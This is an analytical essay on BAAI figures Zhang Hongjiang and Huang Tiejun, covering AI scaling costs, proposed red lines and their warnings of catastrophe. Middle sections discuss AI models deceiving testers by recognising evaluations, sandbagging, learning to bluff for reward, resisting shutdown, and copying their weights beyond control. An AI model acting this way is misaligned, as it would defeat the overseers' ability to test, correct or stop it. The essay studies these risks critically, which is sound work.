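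According to the summary, "ChatGPT3.0" turned the field around, but there was no such product. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. Whoever made the error, it is a reason to be careful with the summary's numbers.

### Robots, scale and a "new Moore's law"

Zhang began with multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was then in the news. He expected such models to become the brain of robots and self-driving cars, turning today's information systems into "action systems". In one demonstration he described, someone tells a robot to pick the extinct animal out of a pile of toys, and it picks the dinosaur. In another, the robot hears that someone is thirsty and chooses a bottle of water. Older robots could fetch a named object but could not work out what an abstract instruction referred to.

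He credited this progress to the scaling law, the observation that models become more capable as developers make them larger and train them on more data. According to the summary, a model trained on a few billion pieces of data could solve only some language problems, but one trained on more than 500 billion could solve practically all of them. That is an exaggeration, since language models in 2024 still made up facts. Zhang was just as confident at a panel in Beijing around the same time, saying, "If you are doing this, you will believe in Scaling Law", in the translation published by Bit Wise. He did not consider people who expected the method to reach its limits soon to be real practitioners. He has a commercial interest in being right, as he had joined the venture capital firm Source Code Capital in 2017.

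Zhang summed up the trend as a "new Moore's law", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his version, model capability rises by a generation every one to two years, the cost of training falls to a quarter every 18 months, and the cost of inference (running a trained model to answer a request) falls to a tenth every four months.

The training figure implies that the cost would fall by about 60 per cent a year, to a sixteenth after three years. The inference cost would fall much faster. With three four-month periods in a year, it would drop to a thousandth after one year and a billionth after three. An inference job that cost a million dollars in March 2024 would cost a thousand dollars a year later and a tenth of a cent in March 2027.

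Prices have fallen fast, but more slowly than the rate Zhang gave. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* puts the August 2024 price of a GPT-3.5-level model at about 1/266 of its price at the end of 2022. At Zhang's rate, it would have dropped to 1/100,000 in those 20 months. Yan Junjie, who runs the Chinese AI company MiniMax, said in July 2025 that inference costs for leading models had fallen about tenfold in a year, according to TechNode's *MiniMax CEO predicts another 10x drop in AI inference costs* (2025). He expected another tenfold fall to take one to two years.

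Part of the disagreement is about whether the falling price is for a fixed level of ability or a fixed size of model. The Tsinghua researchers found that every 3.5 months, a model with half as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) could match the best earlier one. If running costs are proportional to size, smaller models alone would make the same ability almost eleven times cheaper each year. A model of fixed size can't benefit from this and gets cheaper much more slowly. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that a model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90 per cent less to run in 2030 than in 2025.

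| Estimate | What stays the same | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's speech | Unclear | 4 months |
| Tsinghua University, price of GPT-3.5's level | Ability | About 8 months |
| Tsinghua University, shrinking models only | Ability | About 12 months |
| Yan, as TechNode reports | Being a leading model | About 12 months |
| Gartner, forecast | Size | Under 5 years |

Zhang's figure may come from a single episode. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90 per cent since December, a tenfold fall in about three months. A company can make one such cut by improving the efficiency of a new product, but it can't keep making three a year. At Yan's rate, the thousandfold fall would take three years instead of one, and large models would still spread quickly, so the mistake does not greatly weaken Zhang's broader point.

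### Why the machines would learn faster

Zhang began his argument that AI is dangerous with Hinton's conclusion that digital computation had overtaken biological computation. Digital systems can learn from each other and pass their accumulated knowledge on to the next system.

Suppose a developer makes a thousand copies of a neural network and trains each on a different set of medical records. The developer can then combine the changes so that every copy benefits from all thousand sets. A thousand doctors would have to explain to each other what they had learned, which is slow and loses a lot of detail, and their successors would have to start medical school from the beginning. However, combining changes like this only works between copies of the same network.

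The Chinese summary calls it an advantage in *xiaolü*, or efficiency. Hinton's point makes sense only if efficiency means how quickly knowledge spreads. It can't mean energy efficiency, because a brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre that trains large models can use millions of times as much.

According to the summary, human learning ability has risen gently in a more or less straight line, while machines' learning ability grows exponentially, so machines overtake people at some point.

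But sharing does not by itself produce exponential growth. A thousand copies may learn a thousand times as fast as one, but their progress would still be linear unless the number of copies or the speed of each kept multiplying. Zhang's cost figures could supply that growth, because if training gets four times cheaper every 18 months, the same budget buys four times as much of it. But four times as much training doesn't make a model four times as capable. If every tenfold increase in training added the same amount of ability, exponential growth in training would produce only linear growth in ability.

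The human line is also debatable. It fairly describes one person's brain, which learns about as fast as our ancestors' brains did, but humanity as a whole has sped up its learning with writing, printing and universities, and may do so again with AI.

### When the curves cross

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the crossing depends on. Human ability starts at 100 and gains one point a year, while machine ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. In the last column, machine ability grows almost as fast at first but levels off towards 90.

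| Years from start | People | Machine that keeps doubling | Machine that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 102 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 104 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 106 | 64 | 38 |
| 8 | 108 | 256 | 67 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,024 | 83 |

The machine that keeps doubling overtakes people during the seventh year. Different starting points would change the date but not the result, because an exponential curve eventually passes any straight line. The machine that levels off never overtakes them. After four years, however, the two machines score 16 and 14, a difference too small to detect in something as vague as learning ability. Past growth can't show which curve AI is on, so much of the argument rests on Zhang's confidence that scaling will continue. He was still confident in December 2024. TMTPost's *Multimodal Large Models on the Horizon, and the AGI Singularity Is Approaching* (2024) quotes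 him as saying that even if gains from initial training slowed, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had opened "a new dimension".

A single score also hides the fact that machines surpass people at different tasks at different times. Computers passed people at chess in the 1990s but were still poor at folding laundry in 2024. The summary contains the much stronger claim that AGI will soon surpass human intelligence "in every respect", which would require machines to be better than people at all of these tasks.

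### From lost jobs to extinction

Zhang argued that when machines destroyed jobs in the past, people learned new ones, but if machines learn faster than people, they will take the new jobs as well. At the Beijing panel, he illustrated this with the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who lost to the computer Deep Blue and then expected machines to be a great help to human players. Zhang observed that the machines no longer need people's help. In December 2025, he made the same argument about superintelligence, which he called the first major technological revolution that could reduce the number of human jobs, according to a TMTPost report by Zhang Xinyue (2025).

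Even if machines become better than people at every job, people could keep the jobs for which machine time is too valuable. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him because every hour she spends typing is an hour away from surgery. But this protects people only while machine time is scarce, and the "new Moore's law" implies that it won't be scarce for long. The falling costs Zhang described therefore make his warning about jobs more plausible.

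According to the summary, the most frightening outcome is a system that can improve itself, rather than unemployment. Such a system would create "deep-seated risks" for humanity. The next sentence discusses how to avoid a global catastrophe, without any explanation of how the system would cause one.

Like Huang's 2015 essay, the argument leaves out the premise that a more capable system would act against people. The machine that scores 1,024 in the table might be an excellent doctor that does whatever its patients ask. It could still put people out of work, which requires only ability and a low price, but it would not wipe them out unless its aims were harmful or incompatible with human survival.

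The optimistic half of the speech covers the other things a dangerous machine would need. One is a way to act in the world, and Zhang expected large models to control robots and vehicles. The machine would also have to get past the people who tried to stop it. If running costs fall tenfold in a year, a company that could afford a hundred copies of a model can afford a thousand, but it won't have ten times as many staff to watch them.

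*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, the 2023 paper by Yao, Hinton, Bengio and others, is more useful for the missing explanation of AI systems' aims. In the journal version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), they warn that companies are trying to build systems that can "autonomously act and pursue goals", and they list an irreversible loss of control among the risks. Even without hating people, a system with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Zhang says only that AI may lead to extinction, which is a weaker claim than the one in Huang's 2021 paper that catastrophe is the default outcome.

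The point where the two curves cross matters less to this danger than its place in the speech suggests. A system would only have to be good at AI research to start improving itself, and it might do so while still behind people at most other things. A government that waited for the curves to cross could act too late.

### "Red lines" and "clear boundaries"

In the closing paragraph, Zhang asks people to draw "red lines" (*hongxian*) and develop safety technology that keeps AI from crossing them. The English version has "clear boundaries" instead.

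The Chinese term, "red line", is stronger than "clear boundaries". In Chinese policy, a red line is usually a limit that officials must not let anyone cross, and sometimes it is an exact number. The best-known example is the farmland red line, which requires the country to keep at least 1.8 billion *mu* (120 million hectares) of arable land. "Clear boundaries" could describe a company's rules on when staff may use a chatbot. The translation also obscures the link to the Beijing statement, whose English text uses "red lines". The translator may only have wanted smoother English, but someone who read only that version would probably underestimate what Zhang was asking for.

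The summary does not list the red lines. Zhang most likely meant the ones he had just signed, since the one on self-improvement addresses exactly the danger he described. That red line rules out only self-improvement "without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. A laboratory could let a model redesign its successor if someone approved the work and took part in it.

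In this sentence, Zhang describes lines that an AI might cross and that engineers have to stop it from crossing. A rule for developers could instead forbid companies to build a kind of system that nobody knows how to keep from copying itself. That might work even though telling the system not to copy itself would achieve nothing. In the same paragraph, Zhang also mentions better governance, which could include such a rule, but he gives no details.

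### Decisive action, but no slowdown

The request Zhang considered most important was for scientists and policymakers in different countries to work together on safety, which he said was the only way to avoid the disaster. An earlier paragraph that doesn't name him calls for "decisive action" starting that day and for international cooperation on technology, legislation and governance. Putting cooperation first makes sense because a laboratory that keeps to a red line alone may lose its place to one that doesn't.

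Other speakers in the same session were more specific. According to the forum's summary of the next panel, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua asked for labels on AI-generated digital people and a register linking every robot to a person or company legally responsible for it. He also wanted red lines, and cited the Beijing statement. Andrew Forrest, chair of the mining company Fortescue, feared that a "super-intelligent species" would overtake humanity if nobody regulated AI, and wanted an agreed way for people to take control if something went wrong.

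At the Beijing panel, Zhang Hongjiang went well beyond the general appeal in his speech and said that any AI model released in future should pass a safety certification. He also proposed spending 10 or 15 per cent on safety, based on a comparison with nuclear power. He had heard at a closed meeting that safety takes up 95 per cent of research and development spending on plant equipment, and he believed the figure but gave no source for it. The comparison makes his own proposal look low. A reactor accident can ruin a region but can't kill everyone on earth, so if AI might, it is hard to see why AI safety should need a smaller share of spending.

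Zhang does not ask anyone to slow down in the summary, although his own description of the curves would support doing so. If the machine in the table doubled every two years instead of every year, it would overtake people in the fourteenth year instead of the seventh, and researchers would have about twice as long to develop the safety technology he wants. He would probably answer that a general slowdown also delays the benefits, which he expected to be enormous, while red lines affect only the few systems that come close to them.

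That is a reasonable preference if somebody enforces the lines, because enforcement would stop any developer whose next model might cross them. But Zhang did not say who should check the models or what should happen to a developer who went ahead anyway.

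## Zhang Hongjiang's interviews on deception, self-replication and competition

In an interview three months after his forum speech, Zhang warned about deception by AI systems, which could make any check on red lines useless. His demand that "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans" is the headline of the Financial Times' *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024), published on 27 June. According to the line below the headline, he considers international collaboration the key.

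The financial-data company Eulerpool summarised the rest of the interview the same day in *Zhang Hongjiang* (2024). By its account, Zhang warned that more powerful systems might copy and improve themselves, and said that China and the United States in particular needed to work together on such risks. He also praised Britain's role in the previous year's government summit on AI. Eulerpool paraphrases him and gives little of his reasoning, so the explanations below of why these abilities are dangerous may not be his.

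### Testing a system that can deceive

Huang and his co-authors had warned in 2021 that conduct in early tests may not predict later reliability. Tests are weaker evidence if the model can recognise them. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 300, the chance that 1,000 realistic tests would all miss this is about 3.5 per cent, so a clean result is good evidence that the fault is rarer than one in 300. But a model that recognised the tests and behaved well in them would pass them all, however often it gave dangerous answers to customers.

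Such a model would have to be very good at recognising tests. If it mistook one test in 100 for ordinary work and misbehaved each time, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be about 1 in 23,000. Testers can therefore gain a lot by making tests look like real work. A more cautious deceptive model would behave well whenever it was unsure and misbehave only in situations that nobody could have staged. This would at least make it safer in everyday use.

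Supervision has the same weakness. A supervisor who checks one action in ten learns something about the other nine only if the system can't tell which ones he will check.

A model might also hide what it can do. MIRI describes a Chinese text that lists deception among the risks of AI models and covers industry reports of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. Sandbagging would defeat a red line that depends on capability, such as one against helping people build weapons, because evaluators can't easily prove that a model that failed a test was trying to pass.

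Taken literally, the headline is too broad, because a program that plays poker has to bluff and a novelist's assistant has to be able to write a convincing liar. Zeng's first red line has a similar problem. A ban on systems that can deceive the people responsible for them would be closer to the red line Zhang signed in March, and it would protect what matters most here, the ability to find and correct faults.

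### Copies and successors

To copy itself beyond its makers' control, a model would need access to the file that holds its parameters, a way to send the file to an outside computer, and enough computing power to run it there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running it would probably be harder, because a model that size needs a group of expensive chips that someone would have to rent or steal.

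Once an AI has made several copies of itself, switching off the original is not enough. If investigators had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 20 copies, they would have only about a 12 per cent chance of finding them all. Any copy they missed could start replicating again. It could also be in another country, and an American regulator can't switch off a computer in China, which is a good reason for Zhang's emphasis on cooperation.

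Self-improvement causes a different problem, because a test applies only to the version tested. At the Beijing panel in March, Zhang had said that every model should pass a safety certification before release. If certification takes three months and a system produces an improved version of itself every month, the fourth version is ready by the time the first is certified. The developer could wait for each certificate before running the next version, but that would slow improvement to the pace of inspection, and Zhang had not asked for a slowdown in his speech.

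Zhang also talked to the Financial Times about how American export controls on chips affect China's long-term AI development, according to Eulerpool. These controls might slow the development of dangerous AI systems as well as useful ones, at least in China. But they may also make the Chinese government less willing to let the United States inspect its laboratories. Eulerpool does not report whether Zhang discussed this trade-off.

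### Russell's book and the reward for lying

Zhang took an interest in the control of AI before ChatGPT made the subject popular. In February 2022 an analyst at Concordia, which promotes safe AI with a focus on China, told a conference that Huang Tiejun and BAAI's chair, a post Zhang then held, had endorsed the Chinese translation of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2021. The analyst later posted this part of the talk in reply to jskatt under the forum question *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* According to the same post, Zhang also discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at a leading Chinese AI conference. The analyst gave no date for this discussion, but it must have taken place before the talk.

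Russell argues in the book that developers make a basic mistake by giving a machine a fixed objective. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable machine may sacrifice it. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. The Concordia analyst said that many Chinese safety researchers were working on robustness and interpretability at the time, and fewer on how to specify goals. By praising the book, Huang and Zhang publicly supported a neglected part of the field, although such praise commits a laboratory's leaders to much less than signing a statement on red lines.

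Zhang's December 2025 remark about deception fits Russell's argument well. He said models may develop "lying behaviors" as they learn to optimise for rewards, according to TMTPost's *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (2025).

For example, suppose human graders give a model one point for every answer that looks right. When the model doesn't know the answer, it can admit this and get nothing, or it can bluff. If graders believe two bluffs in three, bluffing scores higher on average, and training strengthens the habit. The graders could deduct points for every bluff they catch, but each deduction would have to exceed two points to make bluffing score worse than admitting ignorance. If they believed 99 bluffs in 100, it would have to exceed 99 points.

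So the better a model gets at sounding right, the harder it is for people to train it not to bluff. Graders could also give points for admitting ignorance, but if "I don't know" earned full marks, training would not encourage the model to attempt an answer. A model can bluff without wanting to deceive anyone. A bluffing chatbot is a long way from a system that hides its aims from its makers, but in both cases training has rewarded what people believe over what is true.

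### What Zhang thought would be different

The panel with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, took place in late March 2024, within about a week of the forum speech. Li thought Chinese companies had many opportunities in AI applications because they had done very well with mobile internet applications. Zhang disagreed, saying, "This time may be really different from before," in the translation published by Bit Wise. He was talking about business, though out of context the remark could be read as a warning about catastrophe.

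Zhang reasoned that a company could make a living from one good product when each AI product did one thing, but AGI is meant to do everything. He said that some companies went bankrupt whenever OpenAI added a feature. He compared small developers to the software companies that feared Microsoft's operating system in the 1990s. A company with a specialised model that scores 70 points would always have to worry that someone would release a general model that scores 90.

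Li replied that a small model might also score 90 and cost less to run. Zhang answered that ChatGPT had killed all kinds of translation software. When Li pointed out that some American companies had found GPT-4 expensive or disappointing, Zhang said this only meant that GPT-4 had not reached 90 points yet. Almost no evidence could count against this argument, because Zhang could treat every failure of a large model as a reason to expect a better one. Li's point about cost is harder to dismiss. A hospital that needs a program only for sorting X-rays has little reason to pay for one that also writes text, unless the general program is cheaper.

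If Zhang was right about the market, safety becomes harder to fund. A laboratory that spends 15 per cent of its budget on safety, the upper figure he suggested on the panel, would lose a few customers to an equally funded rival that spends less, if customers divide their business roughly according to quality. It could lose almost all of them if nearly everyone chooses the best model. Zhang observed that Google had 90 per cent of the search market, while Microsoft had gained only 3 per cent after more than twenty years. In a market like that, a laboratory can keep spending on safety only if its rivals have to do the same. His commercial argument therefore supports his request for certification of every model, though it also helps to explain why companies might resist certification.

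When an audience member asked about a plan by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to spend seven trillion dollars on chips, Zhang called the figure a reasonable prediction from the scaling law and said that such a sum might be necessary to make current models 1,000 times larger. In the same discussion he justified spending 10 or 15 per cent on safety by saying that AI "may also lead to human extinction". Ten per cent of Altman's figure would be 700 billion dollars. That would pay for a great deal of safety research, but the researchers would be trying to control models far larger than any they had studied.

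### Jobs and world models in December 2025

Zhang later spoke with Jany Hejuan Zhao, the head of NextFin.AI, at the T-EDGE conference, which ran from 8 to 21 December 2025. TMTPost's edited report of the conversation has to be read with some care. For example, it has Zhang equating one megawatt of power with 500,000 AI chips. That would leave only two watts for each chip, so the figure should presumably be a gigawatt.

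He repeated his forum speech's argument about jobs, this time saying that superintelligence was "fundamentally eliminating work itself". He said the jobs at risk included those of truck drivers, office workers, journalists and junior analysts. He discussed a basic income and new taxes, and was interested in an American plan for children's investment accounts, which would give people a share in the growth of companies instead of a fixed payment. Shares would suit a future in which most income comes from machines, but an account that pays out in twenty years wouldn't support someone who has just lost a job.

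Zhang also said that people can delay technological progress but can't halt it. A delay mostly postpones job losses, though it gives older workers time to retire. It could be decisive in dealing with deception by a model if it gave researchers time to find a reliable way to detect it.

Much of the conversation was about competition. Zhang thought Chinese teams were good at individual breakthroughs but would find it harder to combine chips, computing clusters and power supply. He expected the next advances to come partly from world models, which learn how a physical scene changes so that a robot can predict what its actions will do. In the meantime, he saw a bubble in Chinese robotics, with hundreds of companies but few machines that could work without remote control. He put general-purpose robots five to ten years away. If he is right, a dangerous AI system would for some time need people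 or ordinary networked machines to act in the physical world.

His confidence in scaling had weakened a little. In March 2024 he had dismissed people who expected it to reach its limits soon. Now he said scaling was less efficient than three to five years earlier and the curve was flatter, though still far from its limit. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same conversation that AI's intelligence was improving exponentially. He may have meant that reasoning models would compensate for this, since he thought their scaling had only just begun.

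### Whether his emphasis changed

The panel is good evidence that Zhang was thinking about both catastrophe and economics in the same month, although the two headlines might suggest that he had moved from the first to the second. He talked about jobs when the moderator asked about jobs, and about extinction when the moderator asked how to deal with the risks of open-source models. He was already repeating a prediction, which he credited to a popular historian, that 97 per cent of people might one day not work.

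The questions probably explain much of the difference in December 2025 too. His host, Zhao, was willing to discuss danger. She also interviewed Hinton for the conference, and TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* is largely about how people might survive a superintelligence. She may have wanted different things from a famous critic of AI and from an investor. Zhang still ended by talking about deception, which he called a critical technical challenge. His remedy does seem to have changed. In 2024 he stressed agreements between countries, while in TMTPost's account he treats trustworthy AI mainly as a problem for engineers.

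The Financial Times called Zhang the founder of BAAI, so its readers had reason to connect his views with the academy. TMTPost introduced him as a venture partner at Source Code Capital, so his remarks there are better evidence of his own views than of BAAI's.

Source Code Capital has invested in ByteDance, Meituan and the carmaker Li Auto, according to Bit Wise, so on the panel Zhang was contradicting the head of research at a company his firm had backed. That makes it less likely he was just promoting its investments. Still, a prediction that AI will do almost everyone's job implies an enormous market, which an AI investor would like others to believe in. He gains much less from warning that models may lie, because few customers want to pay for a product they can't trust.

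## Building large models while warning about them

Huang Tiejun signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. About two years later he told The Intellectual, a Chinese science outlet, that people had found the path to AGI and should now push further along it. The interview was prompted by a paper in *Nature* on Emu3, a BAAI model that handles text, images and video in one network. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* contains the interview in English. Huang discusses how to build AGI at length but doesn't mention what could go wrong.

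### One network for words, pictures and robot arms

Emu3 is trained by next-token prediction, the method behind ChatGPT. A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of one. In training, the model predicts the next token in a sequence, and each wrong prediction leads to a small change in its parameters. To write, it adds its prediction to the sequence and predicts again. After "the cup fell off the table and", a well-trained model gives "broke" a much higher probability than "sang".

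The developers first had to turn pictures into symbols. The preprint *Emu3* (2024) describes a tokenizer, a program that converts an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 tokens, each picked from a fixed set of 32,768. Each token takes 15 bits, so the image fits into less than 8 kilobytes, about a hundredth of the size of the raw pixels. Four frames of video fit into the same number of tokens. The model can take in 131,072 tokens at once, enough for 128 frames, or about five seconds of video.

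A single network with 8 billion parameters then predicts all of these tokens in the same way. Most other developers used one system to interpret pictures and another to produce them, usually a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In a single sequence, a 50-word caption comes with 4,096 image tokens, so BAAI's team counted errors on image tokens at half weight to keep pictures from dominating the training. When three people judged the output for each of 100 prompts, they rated Emu3 above the image model SDXL and about level with OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

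A robot's movements can also be represented as tokens. Given a camera image and the instruction "open the drawer", for example, a model could predict an arm movement as it would predict a word. Huang says that BAAI tested a version of Emu3 in this way on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm carries out several instructions in a row, and that it did as well as models designed for robots. This matters for safety because if the output controls a real arm, a wrong prediction can cause a wrong physical movement rather than just a bad sentence.

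### What Huang claimed

Huang dates the turning point to 2018, when OpenAI built its first GPT model. Before then, he says, designers controlled every piece of a system's logic "almost like gods". Since then, data has shaped the models, and nobody fully understands how. He thinks next-token prediction works because all intelligence uses the past to infer the future, as when an animal decides to flee or an economist makes a forecast.

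He is less certain than the headline suggests. He says that extending the method to every kind of data "is still just our belief" and needs testing. In June 2026 he also told BAAI's conference that AI would eventually need neural structures more powerful than the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, according to Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026). So he seems to have meant only that people know which way to go, even if they don't yet have everything they need.

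Huang thinks that whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. If it requires self-awareness, he thinks nobody has achieved it, or at least that the question is open. If it only means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks, as people can, he believes "we already have it", since large models outperform many humans and can pass as human in conversation. The second claim is plausible for desk work but much less so for physical work. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, told Zheng in June 2026 that robots still adapt poorly to new settings and that it would be a long time before they were common in homes.

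People could treat precautions against AGI as work for the 2040s as long as the term meant the conscious, brain-like machine of the 2021 paper. If a kind of AGI without self-awareness already exists, some of those precautions are overdue. Two of the three sources of risk in the 2021 paper don't depend on self-awareness, which would weaken any reply from Huang that the self-aware kind is the dangerous one.

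Huang also rejects the view that scaling has reached its limits. He says that only language data is running out, and that developers can add data on materials, scientific experiments and molecules. He concludes that scaling will not end because the world is infinitely complex. This doesn't follow, because even if there is always more to learn, larger models may not be able to learn it at an affordable cost.

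His proposal carries a risk of misuse that he doesn't discuss. A model trained on molecular measurements could be very useful for designing medicines, and for the same reason might help someone design a toxin. One of the red lines Huang signed in 2024 prohibits AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who trained a model on such data would have to find out how close it came to crossing that line.

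### Silence in March, levels of danger in June

None of the interviewer's 14 questions was about risk. The outlet asked how the model worked and why *Nature* had published it, and an editor may have cut remarks on other subjects. Huang did not discuss danger either when he explained Emu3 to a general newspaper. *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙”* (Jin, 2026) reports that he compared the model to a player in a word-chain game and said that humanity is steadily advancing towards AGI. He may still worry about risk, even though he did not mention it in either piece.

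Huang was still thinking about risk. On 13 June 2026 he closed a session on AI and neuroscience at BAAI's conference with a speech that covered the academy's models one by one. He quoted the Turing line that had ended his 2015 essay, then returned to a scale of AGI development he had first presented in 2024.

| Level | State of AI | What Huang expects for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below humans in cognition; already past | Other people misuse AI |
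| 1 | Above humans in cognition; happening now | They "lie flat" (stop trying) or learn "rational trust" |
| 2 | Above humans in body as well; about 2035 | They can no longer control AI physically |
| 3 | Perception and cognition combine to produce consciousness | "The rise of the machines" |
| 4 | Self-awareness | They may become an inferior species |
| 5 | Independent of human knowledge and brain design | AGI may explore the universe alone |

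Huanqiu gives only a summary, and its muddled sentence on Level 2 literally means that humans exceed their ability to control AI. The meaning given in the table is almost certainly the intended one.

Level 2 puts a loss of control about nine years away, before AI is conscious. BAAI's robot models are attempts to give AI the physical skill described at this level. In the same speech, Huang presented work towards embodied AI and predicted that people would be unable to control its eventual result. The summary includes no proposal to stop at Level 1.

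It also leaves out why stronger machines would be uncontrollable. People have long controlled cranes and bulldozers, which are far stronger than any person. To be uncontrollable, robots would have to resist their operators or be too numerous for anyone to stop them all. Level 3 is even less clear. Emu3 already combines perception and cognition in some sense, since it processes images and language in one network, but Huang doesn't claim that it is conscious. Unless he specifies what kind of combination he means, nobody can tell whether BAAI is close to it.

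### Aircraft before aerodynamics

The interviewer twice pointed out that nobody can fully explain how large models work. Huang treated this as an objection to describing them as intelligent or scientific, and called the objection "a typical bookish mindset". He said that the Wright brothers flew before the theory of flight was mature, and that people who wait for a complete theory might not build AI even in 300 years. He thinks engineering and scaling should take priority, and that future researchers will discover the principles.

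The 2021 paper described models that people can't interpret as a source of danger, and a better understanding of AGI as the first defence. Huang may not have written those passages himself. He also says that he once thought understanding had to come first but later "liberated" himself from the idea, apparently by 2019, judging by his survey of brain-like machines. Still, he put his name to a paper that placed this defence at the research stage. Leaving the principles to future researchers delays that defence until after the systems are in use.

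He is partly right about the order. Some building has to come before the science, because nobody can study the inside of a network that doesn't exist yet. Emu3's failures are also minor, since a picture of a hand with six fingers harms no one. Waiting for a complete theory before training Emu3 would have improved safety very little.

But the history of flight gives much less support to scaling before understanding. The Wrights tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel before they built their powered aircraft, so they knew a good deal about how a wing behaved even where they couldn't explain it. Aircraft then took decades to grow into 500-seat airliners, and engineers learned from each generation.

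Early aircraft builders learned partly from crashes. In 1908 a propeller broke on an aircraft that Orville Wright was demonstrating to the US Army, killing his passenger. Wright survived and went on building aircraft, and nobody else was hurt. A crash is terrible for the people on board, but it is local, and investigators can examine the wreckage. After an irreversible loss of control over AI, nobody would be in a position to make the next version safer.

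Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of AI carried a 1 per cent risk of an irreversible disaster. Over 50 generations, the chance of at least one would be about 40 per cent. With aircraft, the total would be lower because engineers could learn from an early crash and make later flights safer. They could not do this with AI if the first disaster left no chance to correct later systems. The true risk for models like Emu3 is surely far below 1 per cent, so the comparison with aircraft is sound for now, but by Huang's own scale it would stop being sound around 2035.

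Good tests might partly replace a theory, as the wind tunnel did. Huang accepts that people can measure intelligence, but he says any finite measurement gives only "a small window" into it. The same must then be true of a safety test, which gives people more reason to want to know how the model works before they rely on it.

### From Wudao to Physis

BAAI first became widely known for the size of its models. In June 2021 it announced Wudao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The comparison exaggerated the difference, because Wudao used only part of its network for each token. BAAI's later models are much smaller but handle more kinds of data.

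| Model | Date | Parameters, where known | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wudao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Text and images |
| Emu | July 2023 | | Text and images |
| Emu3 | September 2024 | 8 billion | Text, images and video |
| RoboBrain 2.0 | June 2025 | | Controlling robots |
| Emu3.5 | October 2025 | 34 billion | Predicting how scenes change |
| Physis-v0.1 | June 2026 | | Predicting physical states |
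| RoboBrain Orca | June 2026 | | Controlling robots |

*Emu* (2023) presented a model designed to predict "the next visual or text token", but it relied on a diffusion model to generate images. Emu3 generates images without one. Gong (2024) reported in *Chinese AI Model Emu3 Handles Text, Image, Video Seamlessly* that when BAAI launched Emu3 in October 2024, the team expected people to use it in robot brains and self-driving cars. In June 2025, according to GMT8 Press (2025), BAAI grouped Emu3 with a brain-science model, a model of molecules and RoboBrain 2.0 under the name Wujie, and described the aim as "physical AGI".

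Training data grew faster than model size between Emu3 and Emu3.5. Parameters rose about fourfold, while training video rose from 15 years' worth to 790, as Wang told the People's Daily in *年轻人如何在人工智能领域展现才华* (2025). Huang says that Emu3.5 began to show an ability to predict how the physical world behaves, which he takes as evidence that scaling works beyond language.

Physis converts video, depth measurements, 3D scans and touch data into one compressed description of a physical situation, then predicts the next situation rather than the next picture. In an interview printed beside Zheng's report, Wang said this was needed because a robot must be able to predict that a cup pushed off a table will fall, while a video generator can show a pig flying because its training included science-fiction films.

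BAAI publishes much of this work. It released Emu3's tokenizer when developers had no comparable public tool for video. *Emu3.5* (2025) promises not only the finished model but also the "full development journey", including how the team prepared the data and ran each stage of training. Someone with enough computing power could use this to build a larger version. Wang likewise said of Physis that BAAI was willing to share all its thinking and progress.

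### What others at BAAI said about risk

Wang signed the Beijing and Venice statements in 2024, but he did not mention catastrophic risk when he presented these models. At the launch of Emu3, he said that next-token prediction could be "a powerful paradigm for multimodal models", CGTN (2024) reported. In the People's Daily interview a year later, he talked about patience, failure and young researchers. In June 2026, he talked about the cost of running agents and the shortage of physical data. Most of his interviewers seem not to have asked about danger. He did mention the safety of household robots, along with their battery life.

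In June, Wang said he expected world models to develop for at least another three to five years, and added that research might get stuck on one problem for years or suddenly take off. He may not have intended this as a remark about risk, but it implies that he, as the laboratory's director, can't count on having years to prepare for a breakthrough.

Tang Jie is not known to have warned of catastrophe when he presented Wudao, and he signed the Venice statement later. Reporters covering these launches hardly mentioned BAAI's own safety researchers. The researchers may have expressed their views in talks that reporters didn't attend, but outsiders can't credit the academy for those.

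The closest thing to a statement from them is a software agent that plays an attacker who wants a harmful protein. According to Zheng, it was one of four agents that BAAI released in June 2026. It looks for points at which an AI agent would reveal dangerous biological knowledge or help design the protein's sequence, so that developers can close these gaps before anyone exploits them. BAAI presented this as a move from repairing damage to rehearsing for it. The software is a concrete defence against a catastrophic risk, whereas most of the warnings did not lead to one.

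### Why a worried laboratory might build anyway

Huang expects people to lose physical control of AI in about 2035, and Zhang Hongjiang told a government forum that it might lead to extinction. Yet the academy they have led builds more capable models every year and publicly explains how to do the same. A critic could conclude that they either don't believe their warnings or are helping to cause what they fear. Huang's image of the spear and the shield is only a partial answer, because it doesn't explain why BAAI itself should build more capable models.

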